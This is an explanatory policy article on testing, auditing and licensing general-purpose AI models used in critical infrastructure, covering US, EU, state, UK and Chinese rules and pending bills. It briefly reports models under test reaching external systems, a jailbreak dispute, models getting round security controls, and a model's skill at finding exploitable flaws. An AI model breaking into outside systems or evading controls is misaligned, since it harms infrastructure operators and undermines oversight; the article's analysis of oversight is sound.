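# Auditing and testing general-purpose AI models for use in critical infrastructure

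## What does it mean to treat a general-purpose AI model as critical infrastructure?

Developers train a general-purpose AI model on broad data so that it can do many tasks and other companies can build it into many products. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and banks, hospitals and electricity companies now use them too. Since about 2023, researchers, officials and some developers have proposed that governments should have the most capable models tested and audited, much as they do with aircraft, reactors and medicines. They often argue from the claim that AI is, or will soon be, critical infrastructure. People mean at least three things by that claim, and a test that shows whether it is true in one sense can be useless for the others.

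### The model, the product and the use

The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the legal definition of a general-purpose model from the European Union's AI Act. Such a model shows "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products, however the developer sells it.

"Frontier model" is a looser term with two meanings. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) uses it for the most advanced models currently available. Its May 2026 list had seven, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, and newer releases have already overtaken several of them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) instead defines a frontier model as a highly capable model that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A model can meet one definition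 without the other, because the most advanced model may not be dangerous, and a dangerous model remains dangerous after better ones appear. Lawmakers have mostly avoided this problem by setting thresholds for the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which are 10²⁵ in the EU and 10²⁶ in California and New York. Sexton cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, in which at least 30 models had passed the lower threshold by June 2025 and only a handful had passed the higher one.

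On its own a model is a very large file of numbers that turns input into output, and no utility could do much with it. Take an imaginary but ordinary product: an assistant for the control room of a high-voltage grid, where staff keep supply and demand in balance. A software firm starts with a general-purpose model, connects it to alarms, line loadings and the written procedures, and gives it a screen. The assistant recommends what to switch, and a person does the switching. The AI Act calls such a product an AI system and its maker a "downstream provider". The grid company then installs it, trains its staff and decides when they may rely on it. In the Act that company is the "deployer"; in the infrastructure trades it is the operator. (The Act also has the word "operator", but applies it to everyone in the chain, the developer included.)

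The model, the product built around it, and the way operators use it all need testing, because any one of them can fail while the other two are sound. The model may describe a procedure that does not exist, the product may feed the model readings that are five minutes old, or a tired night shift may stop checking the advice. Testing the model alone will not reveal the stale readings, and the software firm cannot find out how the night shift behaves through tests on its own premises.

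Laws that cover only the model therefore leave a good deal out. Sexton argues that such laws do not cover agents, which are products that let a model operate a computer by itself. The gap is narrower in the EU. The European Commission considers the AI Act's existing definitions sufficient because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and usually has an interface, which makes it an AI system as well.

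### Critical and safety-critical

Since 2001, American law has defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The government sorts them into 16 sectors, including dams, nuclear reactors, financial services, healthcare and information technology. The definition has been hard to apply. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes how the Department of Homeland Security's database of critical assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks. Partly for this reason, policy has moved from listing assets to protecting functions, such as keeping electricity flowing when part of the system fails. A good design makes any single part less critical.

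The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2022) defines critical infrastructure by its function, as any asset, facility, equipment, network or system, or any part of one, that is necessary for an essential service. The directive covers eleven sectors: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, food, space, digital infrastructure and public administration. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify the organisations whose disruption would have significant effects. Under this definition, the control-room assistant could itself be critical infrastructure if the grid company could not run the grid without it, but not if staff can switch it off and carry on.

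"Safety-critical" is an engineering term for a system whose failure can kill or injure people or cause major damage. The nearest term in the AI Act is "safety component", a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Safety-critical systems and critical infrastructure only partly overlap. A card-payment network is critical infrastructure even though its failure seldom hurts anyone physically, while a lift's brake is safety-critical but no government would put it on a national list of critical infrastructure. The difference matters because the demanding test regimes that people cite as models for AI, above all those for aircraft and reactors, were developed for safety-critical systems, not for everything listed as critical infrastructure.

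### Component, shared service, means of attack

In the most literal sense, a model can be a component of critical infrastructure, such as an assistant in a grid control room. Evaluators should then test the product as it is used there. They would replay past disturbances in a simulator, with real control-room staff at the desks, and record how often the assistant recommends something dangerous and how often the staff catch it. The model's scores on general exams are weak evidence of either rate.

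A model can also be a shared service on which many operators depend. Suppose a bank's fraud team, a hospital's records office and a grid control room all use products built on the same model, running in the same data centres. Even if each operator's product has passed its own tests, an outage or a faulty update would affect all three at once. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports on a proposal from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation that addresses this risk. In the proposal, Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov argue that AI is "concentrated among a handful of foundation models", so that one attack could spread across several sectors. It would help to audit the developer's security and how it controls changes, and to run exercises in which operators find out how long they can work without the model. Accuracy tests don't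 assess this risk. Somebody also has to map who depends on whom, which no single operator can do alone.

Kelly and Maksimov want the US government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure, with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of its cyber defence. According to Johnson, designation mostly gives a sector access to incident response, security software and threat intelligence, often free of charge. The sector partnerships are voluntary. Requiring AI models to be tested, as aircraft are, would take a separate law.

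The remaining claim is that a model can be a means of attacking infrastructure. The clearest example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and which can find and exploit flaws in the software that banks, hospitals and power grids run on. Such a model matters even to a utility that doesn't use AI. Testers therefore have to examine the model itself before release and establish what hostile users could do with it and whether its safeguards hold, regardless of the developer's intended purpose. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out early on that rules for safety-critical sectors bind the companies in those sectors, not criminals or hostile governments.

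### Six terms for testing

Proposals in this field use half a dozen words that sound alike. The grid assistant can serve to separate them.

An evaluation tests what a model can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions. For example, an evaluator might give the assistant 200 recorded disturbances and count the bad recommendations. The result holds for those disturbances, that version of the model and those instructions, and any wider conclusion needs further justification.

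In an audit, an independent examiner checks the developer's claims, systems and practices against a standard, using information that is not public. If the developer reports that the model gives bad advice in one case out of a hundred, the auditor asks to see the test logs, checks whether anyone discarded unfavorable runs, and interviews the people who did the testing. The auditor may also run evaluations, but the purpose of the audit is to determine whether the developer's account is credible.

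Certification is a formal finding that a product or an organisation meets a stated standard. It is only as good as the standard, and in 2023 Anderljung and colleagues thought that a robust and comprehensive set of evaluation methods for frontier models did not yet exist. Certification can also be voluntary. A grid company might buy a certified assistant because its insurer prefers one, but still be free to buy an uncertified one.

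Licensing removes that freedom by forbidding the activity until an authority approves it. The rule could apply to the grid company, which would need permission to switch the assistant on, or to the developer, which would need permission to release the underlying model or even to train it.

Conformity assessment is the EU's procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before sale. The AI Act applies it to high-risk AI *systems*. If the assistant were classed as high-risk, the firm that built it would be responsible for the assessment, rather than the developer of the model inside. The Act provides for assessments by the provider and for outside bodies that test, certify and inspect.

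A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The grid company might argue that the assistant is safe enough for its control room because staff check every recommendation against an independent calculation before they switch anything, and because they caught every dangerous recommendation in six months of simulator trials. Little of this argument concerns the model, and it would still hold if the model were wrong fairly often. It would fail for the same model in a control room with half the staff and no independent calculation.

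### From the 2023 white paper to Project Glasswing

Anderljung and 23 co-authors from universities, research institutes and companies published their white paper in July 2023. Most proposals at the time would have regulated AI depending on where it was used, with stricter rules for areas such as policing or power stations. The white paper describes such rules as valuable but insufficient, for three reasons. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, and its developer may miss them. Users find ways round safeguards. Models also spread. Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but users had posted it on several websites within a week of its announcement in February 2023.

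They proposed safety standards, reporting duties that would let regulators see what developers were doing, and some means of enforcement. The strictest option was a licence, like those governments already require in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. They did not recommend one for the models of 2023. They thought licensing suits only activities where evidence suggests large-scale harm is possible and other approaches look inadequate.

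Several people who wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, companies that a licensing regime would cover and might also protect from competitors. In a summary with the same title, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager call suspicion about this "healthy" and list industry capture of the regulator among their open questions. The suspicion is fair, but the argument about criminals and hostile governments holds regardless of who makes it.

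The US government's first attempt to apply these ideas to infrastructure was much milder. According to Akin Gump's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024), the Department of Homeland Security and its AI advisory board published a framework on 14 November 2024 that divides roles and responsibilities among cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society and the public sector. Water Power Magazine lists the three kinds of vulnerability in the framework: misuse of AI, attacks on AI systems, and design flaws. Misuse corresponds to the model as a means of attack, and design flaws to the model as a faulty component. The framework has no separate category for the dependence of many operators on one model. All of the responsibilities are voluntary, and Federal News Network's *DHS unveils 'practical' AI responsibilities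 for critical infrastructure* reports that the department left adoption to the companies. In March 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, the department ended the arrangements under which companies and officials had discussed infrastructure risks in confidence since 2006.

A danger that the white paper had treated as hypothetical became real on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, had found thousands of serious and previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used to run firewalls, for 27 years, and it let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without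 detecting the problem. Anthropic attributes these abilities to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning, which also makes it commercially useful.

Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to its launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems first. By May, the partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). In a separate scan of open-source software, reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Repair was much slower. Of 530 such flaws that Anthropic had reported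 to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software, 75 had been fixed by then, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow its reports.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), including some in power, water and healthcare, sectors that were barely represented in the first group. Since October, the partners have been part of a wider programme with three tiers of access for security professionals.

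No licensing authority took part in the original decision. When Sexton wrote that May, the federal government did not regulate the development of frontier models. Anthropic ran the evaluation, judged the result and chose who would get the model, though it suggested that an independent body might be better suited to such work in future. Its restraint did not bind other developers. In June the company expected many of them to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release those models without safeguards against misuse.

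## What testing is already required or agreed?

No American or European law makes a developer obtain a licence before it releases a frontier model. Several arrangements do require or invite testing, though. In early December 2026 the main ones looked like this:

| Arrangement | Who it covers | Subject of the tests | Who sees the result | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer | Skill at cyberattacks | Federal agencies | No penalty in the order |
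| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Whether the company's own safety controls work | The company's board | No legal consequence |
| State laws (details for California) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risks, by the developer's own methods | The public, in summary; the state's emergency office | Fines of up to $1 million for breaking a duty, none for the result itself |
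| EU, general-purpose models | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | Large-scale risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control | European Commission | The Commission can restrict or withdraw the model and fine the developer |
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Makers of products for listed uses, some of them in critical infrastructure | Accuracy, robustness and security in the intended use | The maker; authorities on request | The maker may not sell the product |
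| United Kingdom | Developers that volunteer | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | AI Security Institute | No legal consequence |
| China | Companies offering generative AI to the public | Mainly the content of answers | Internet regulator | The company may not launch |

### A classified test of cyberattack skills

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs federal agencies to build a classified benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, for "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, then decides which models perform well enough on it to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can let the government examine it for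 up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The process is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

The benchmark measures how useful a model would be in a cyberattack, not whether it would give a grid controller sound advice. The government wants to see covered models early because they score high, partly so that defenders can use them, so a high score doesn't count as a failure. The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get better cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate.

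In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Ferren recounts that Trump nearly signed a version of the order with a 90-day review in May, but withdrew it over fears that the delay would hurt American companies competing with China. Nguyen thinks the hardest part is deciding which models to cover. A model that looks unremarkable when tested alone may become a potent hacking tool once it is connected to other software and real networks. A narrow definition would miss such models, but broadening it would overwhelm the few people able to do the testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that developers may decline to take part, and that a federal store of sensitive model details would attract attackers.

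Officials finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and officials from several agencies take part. Officials have encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they will release, which is sensible because results from an early version may not hold for the final one.

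The threshold for coverage is also secret. Officials share it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies that attended the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, but the public and much of the industry don't know which models it covers. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared.

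Keeping the test tasks secret seems reasonable, because developers could train their models on published tasks and attackers could learn from them. Secrecy seems harder to justify for the rules for choosing trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no such criteria are public, and that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes.

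A larger gap is that the framework excludes open models, whose files anyone can download and run. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy as saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two advanced open models from China. Yet Kimi K3 matched or beat the leading American models on at least one independent benchmark when it came out in July. An attacker may well prefer an open model, because no developer can monitor its use or cut off access.

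The order added to voluntary testing that was already under way. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests unreleased models under agreements with their developers. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in giving it access, and by then it had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). SecureWorld describes these five companies as every major American developer, though they do not include Meta. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

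### Does Washington now approve releases?

On 12 June, ten days after the order ruled out mandatory licensing, the government took two newly launched Anthropic models off the market: Fable 5, which is for general use, and Mythos 5, which has weaker safeguards. The Commerce Department used export controls to ban all foreign nationals, including employees of American companies, from using either model. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* attributes the directive partly to a dispute over a possible "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards.

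Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic then suspended both models for all users within a day. On 26 June the government let the company give Mythos 5 to a selected group of American companies and agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the directive entirely. Fable 5 was back on public sale the next day. The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, but lost it within days of the offer.

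OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. It had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. On 8 July the administration gave the broad launch what Axios called a "green light". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes from these events that the framework is voluntary "in name only", because every developer has now seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank firmly opposes the administration, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects mainly to the lack of published rules, court review and any role for Congress.

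In July, CNBC cited two unnamed people as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for their lists of early partners. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays that report and a White House official's denial that the government approves releases.

The OpenAI case looks most like approval before release. OpenAI was ready to launch, officials asked it to hold back, and it launched broadly once they agreed. The Anthropic case was closer to a product recall, since Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and officials used a law about foreigners' access to technology. Both happened before officials had finished the August framework, so they are better evidence of what the administration will do when alarmed than of how it handles an ordinary release under the framework.

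Comparing the American practice to licensing also makes it look better than it is. An aircraft maker knows in advance what it has to demonstrate, and a regulator's approval tells airlines that the aircraft met those requirements. Under the American practice, an AI developer can face the delays of licensing without knowing what would satisfy officials. When officials drop their objections, hospitals and utilities gain little evidence that the model is safe to rely on.

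### The accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" as their term for AI on the same day. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had already disclosed incidents in which models under test reached external systems. Microsoft lets the Commerce Department test its models but did not sign the accord.

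*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that each company promises. The company will monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator will check it again. An independent committee of the board will receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

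Companies check their accounts in roughly this way, with internal controls, internal audit, an outside auditor and an audit committee. But financial auditors work from published accounting standards, and the accord supplies no equivalent. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are meant to do, so weak controls that work as designed could pass. The auditor reports to the board, and the accord doesn't require the company to show the report to the government, the public or the bank that uses the model.

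Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. Its text does state that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done.

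To carry out the accord, the White House set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. It adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force is building a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and has commissioned a study of AI risks, including those to critical infrastructure. Its leaders warned developers that they would not tolerate late notification, but the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

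Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, expects the task force to let the six companies form a self-regulatory organisation. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he compares this organisation to the one through which American brokers regulate themselves, which Clayton oversaw as head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. He also thinks nobody will trust the six companies if they alone decide what safety means and who judges it.

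The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the signatories. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. It must also announce a timetable for technical safety controls by then. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for its controls and will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

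The order of these dates is odd, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards the auditor is supposed to check. The first weeks could still be useful if the auditor helps expose weak standards before the company adopts them, but an auditor who helps write the standards is less independent when judging them.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have gone further than the federal government by putting their rules into law. All three laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 2026 and served as a model for the other two. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

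In California, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, through specified routes such as help with weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or loss of control. The framework must explain how the developer tests for these risks and what level of risk would lead it to act. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, including how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally.

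In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report, misleads the public about its risks or breaks its own safety framework. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours.

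*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains why California lets companies choose their own methods while it collects evidence for later rules. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad methods, but waiting could leave the public exposed, and companies have most of the expertise. Government bodies are supposed to verify what companies say, but California still needs to strengthen its evaluation system and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

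Developers must follow the frameworks they publish, so they can now face financial penalties for breaking promises that used to be voluntary. But developers write these promises themselves, and a vague promise is harder to break. None of the three laws makes a developer wait for a government test or permit before release, sets a public score that every model must reach, or requires anyone to test a model in the hospital or control room that will use it. California requires developers to disclose whether there was an outside evaluation, but does not require them to have one.

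### The European Union's two sets of duties

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for the products built on them. The model rules are strictest for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models advanced enough to cause harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission and evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

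A Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out how developers can comply with the Act. Developers that sign it assess four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They submit a report to the Commission's AI Office around the time of release. They also normally have to use independent outside evaluators, though there are exceptions, such as for a model no riskier than one that has already been through the process. The Code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it when it came out, but developers that don't sign must still satisfy the Act in some other way.

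These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On paper this is the strongest of the Western regimes, but developers release models on their own judgement, and the Commission intervenes afterwards if it disagrees.

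These powers less clearly cover accidents during testing, such as those Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed before the White House accord. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If that exemption covers such accidents, the Act requires a developer to test a dangerous model but does little to regulate accidents during the test.

The other set of duties covers high-risk AI systems. In critical infrastructure, these are systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The maker must manage risks, test the system against metrics and thresholds it chose in advance, design it so that people can oversee it, and keep detailed records. These rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments, part of a package to simplify EU digital law, postponed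 them to 2 December 2027 for these systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products, such as medical devices, that already have their own safety law.

When the infrastructure rules start, the maker will carry out the conformity assessment itself. It will check its own quality system and technical file, sign a declaration and put the CE mark on the product. No outside body has to review the product first, though national authorities can inspect it later and order it off the market. An AI medical device, by contrast, generally counts as high-risk only if medical device law already requires an outside assessment.

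The classification is also narrower than it sounds. The Act's preamble describes a safety component of critical infrastructure as something that protects people, property or the infrastructure itself, but is not needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in data centres. Much depends on the intended use, which the maker states. A control-room assistant that warns of dangerous overloads might qualify, but one that its maker sells for looking up procedures might not, even if staff end up treating its answers as instructions.

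### Britain and China

The United Kingdom relies on developers to give its testers access to models voluntarily. Its AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and tries to break their safeguards, often before release, and publishes some of its findings. It has no power to delay a release. The government announced in 2024 that it would introduce legislation covering developers of the most powerful models, but has not yet done so. Regulators of finance, medicines and energy apply their existing rules to AI in their own sectors.

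China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI capable of influencing public opinion, which in practice includes most public chatbots, have had to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Under the accompanying technical standard, at least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. Most of the test concerns forbidden content, including political content, so a pass is poor evidence that a model is safe in a power station. The rules also exempt companies that use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a Chinese grid company could install an assistant in its control room without this assessment.

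### What none of these rules does

Outside China, no authority has published a level of danger at which a frontier model fails testing. The American threshold is classified, and it determines which models are reviewed, not whether they pass. California and the EU's Code of Practice leave developers to set their own limits. Two developers with the same test result could therefore make opposite decisions about releasing their models, and both would fully comply.

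The EU's duties apply to open models with systemic risk, and the Commission can order a developer to stop distributing one. But regulators cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded, and those copies will keep working.

The AI rules also do not address the risk that many operators will come to depend on one model. Nobody has to map that dependence or rehearse running without the model. The accord's auditors and the evaluators under the EU's Code look at one company at a time.

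Nobody has to test the product with the people who will use it, in the place where they will use it. The EU's high-risk rules come closest. From December 2027, the maker will have to test the system for its intended use, and the operator will have to assign competent people to oversee it. But the operator will not have to test, before using the system, how often those people catch its mistakes, for example in a simulator.

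## What do the main proposals for mandatory testing say?

By December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft had all asked for compulsory testing of frontier models, and members of Congress had written three bills to require it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up an evaluation regime, and would let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ on who does the testing and on how bad the result must be before anyone can act. All three focus on catastrophes and do little to establish whether a model works reliably, a limitation that matters to banks, hospitals and utilities.

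None of the bills is close to passing. The original FRONTIER Act went to House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised it. Senator Adam Schiff, also a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

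| Proposal | Models and risks covered | Who tests | Who can block a release, and why | Start date or status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework (June) | Models above 10²⁵ training operations from large developers; biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research that worsens these | The developer, then an outside evaluator | Several options, including an agency that acts on an evaluator's finding of significant risk | Outside evaluation within six months of enactment |
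| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | Frontier models; catastrophic risk | Outside evaluators, who certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department proves its case | Anthropic plans changes |
| OpenAI's call (September) | Models selected by capability; misalignment and security failures | Independent assessors using common protocols | Models would face an alignment evaluation "gate" before deployment | OpenAI wanted a law before Congress adjourned |
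| Microsoft's paper (December) | The most advanced models; the "most consequential risks" | The developer, outside assessors and government | Government, with limits that tighten as risk rises | Microsoft wants action now |
| FRONTIER Act (details from July) | Models above 10²⁶ operations; at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, by listed routes | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | Main regulations due in 180 days |
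| MONITOR Act | Advanced models, before release | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, by withholding approval | Announced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models, before internal or external use | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Emergency powers almost at once, most duties after 18 months |

### Which developers the rules would cover

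*Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes rules for developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The training threshold matches the EU's and is a tenth of California's. Anthropic thinks dangerous models may become cheaper to train, so it suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

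The July FRONTIER Act sorts developers by size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. Any company that has trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish and follow a safety framework and undergo a yearly compliance audit. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending must hire a licensed verifier to examine their risk controls continuously.

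OpenAI's September proposal requests common protocols for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reports, monitoring for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), written notice when a model gets round security controls, and alignment evaluations before deployment, according to Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Stanciuc remarks that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. A common objection to such rules is that they protect the leading companies, and this proposal could do so, because OpenAI can afford everything on the list and a small competitor might not be able to. OpenAI also openly advocated licensing powerful models during the first wave of AI legislation, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

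Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the July bill, replied in a statement on Capitol Releases that its spending thresholds cover only the handful of companies developing the most powerful models and exclude startups. That is a good answer for FRONTIER, at least, because a company with $4 billion in revenue would not need a verifier. The most expensive duty therefore falls on the incumbents that the rules supposedly protect.

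FRONTIER's thresholds are also flawed because the upper tiers require both high revenue and high spending, and revenue is a poor guide for finding dangerous models. A laboratory that had spent $15 billion on training and sold nothing would belong to neither upper tier, and would not have to publish a safety framework or undergo an audit. Anthropic's formula would cover that laboratory, because high research spending alone is enough.

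The entrenchment objection is stronger against the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release. An established company can live on sales of its previous model while it waits for a decision, but a newcomer may have no previous model to sell. A regulator could reduce the problem with fixed deadlines, but it would need enough staff to meet them.

### Government testers or private ones

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. The other two bills rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that would assess developers. In September, Schiff had been considering an option between these two approaches. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors within the companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard.

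*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues for private verifiers. Evaluators can learn a lot by attacking a model, but they cannot yet tell when they have tested enough to call it safe. They will have to develop the science of testing quickly and rebuild it as models improve. Much of the best independent work comes from small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access developers grant them. Mandatory verification would create a market for these groups' work and give them a right of access to models. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, similarly argues in a statement on Capitol Releases that a competitive market of accountable verifiers can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules can.

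This is a reasonable argument for paying many people to invent tests, but a weaker one for letting private firms judge the results, because if nobody knows when a model is safe, a licensed verifier doesn't either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories. With so few to assess, a government could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch.

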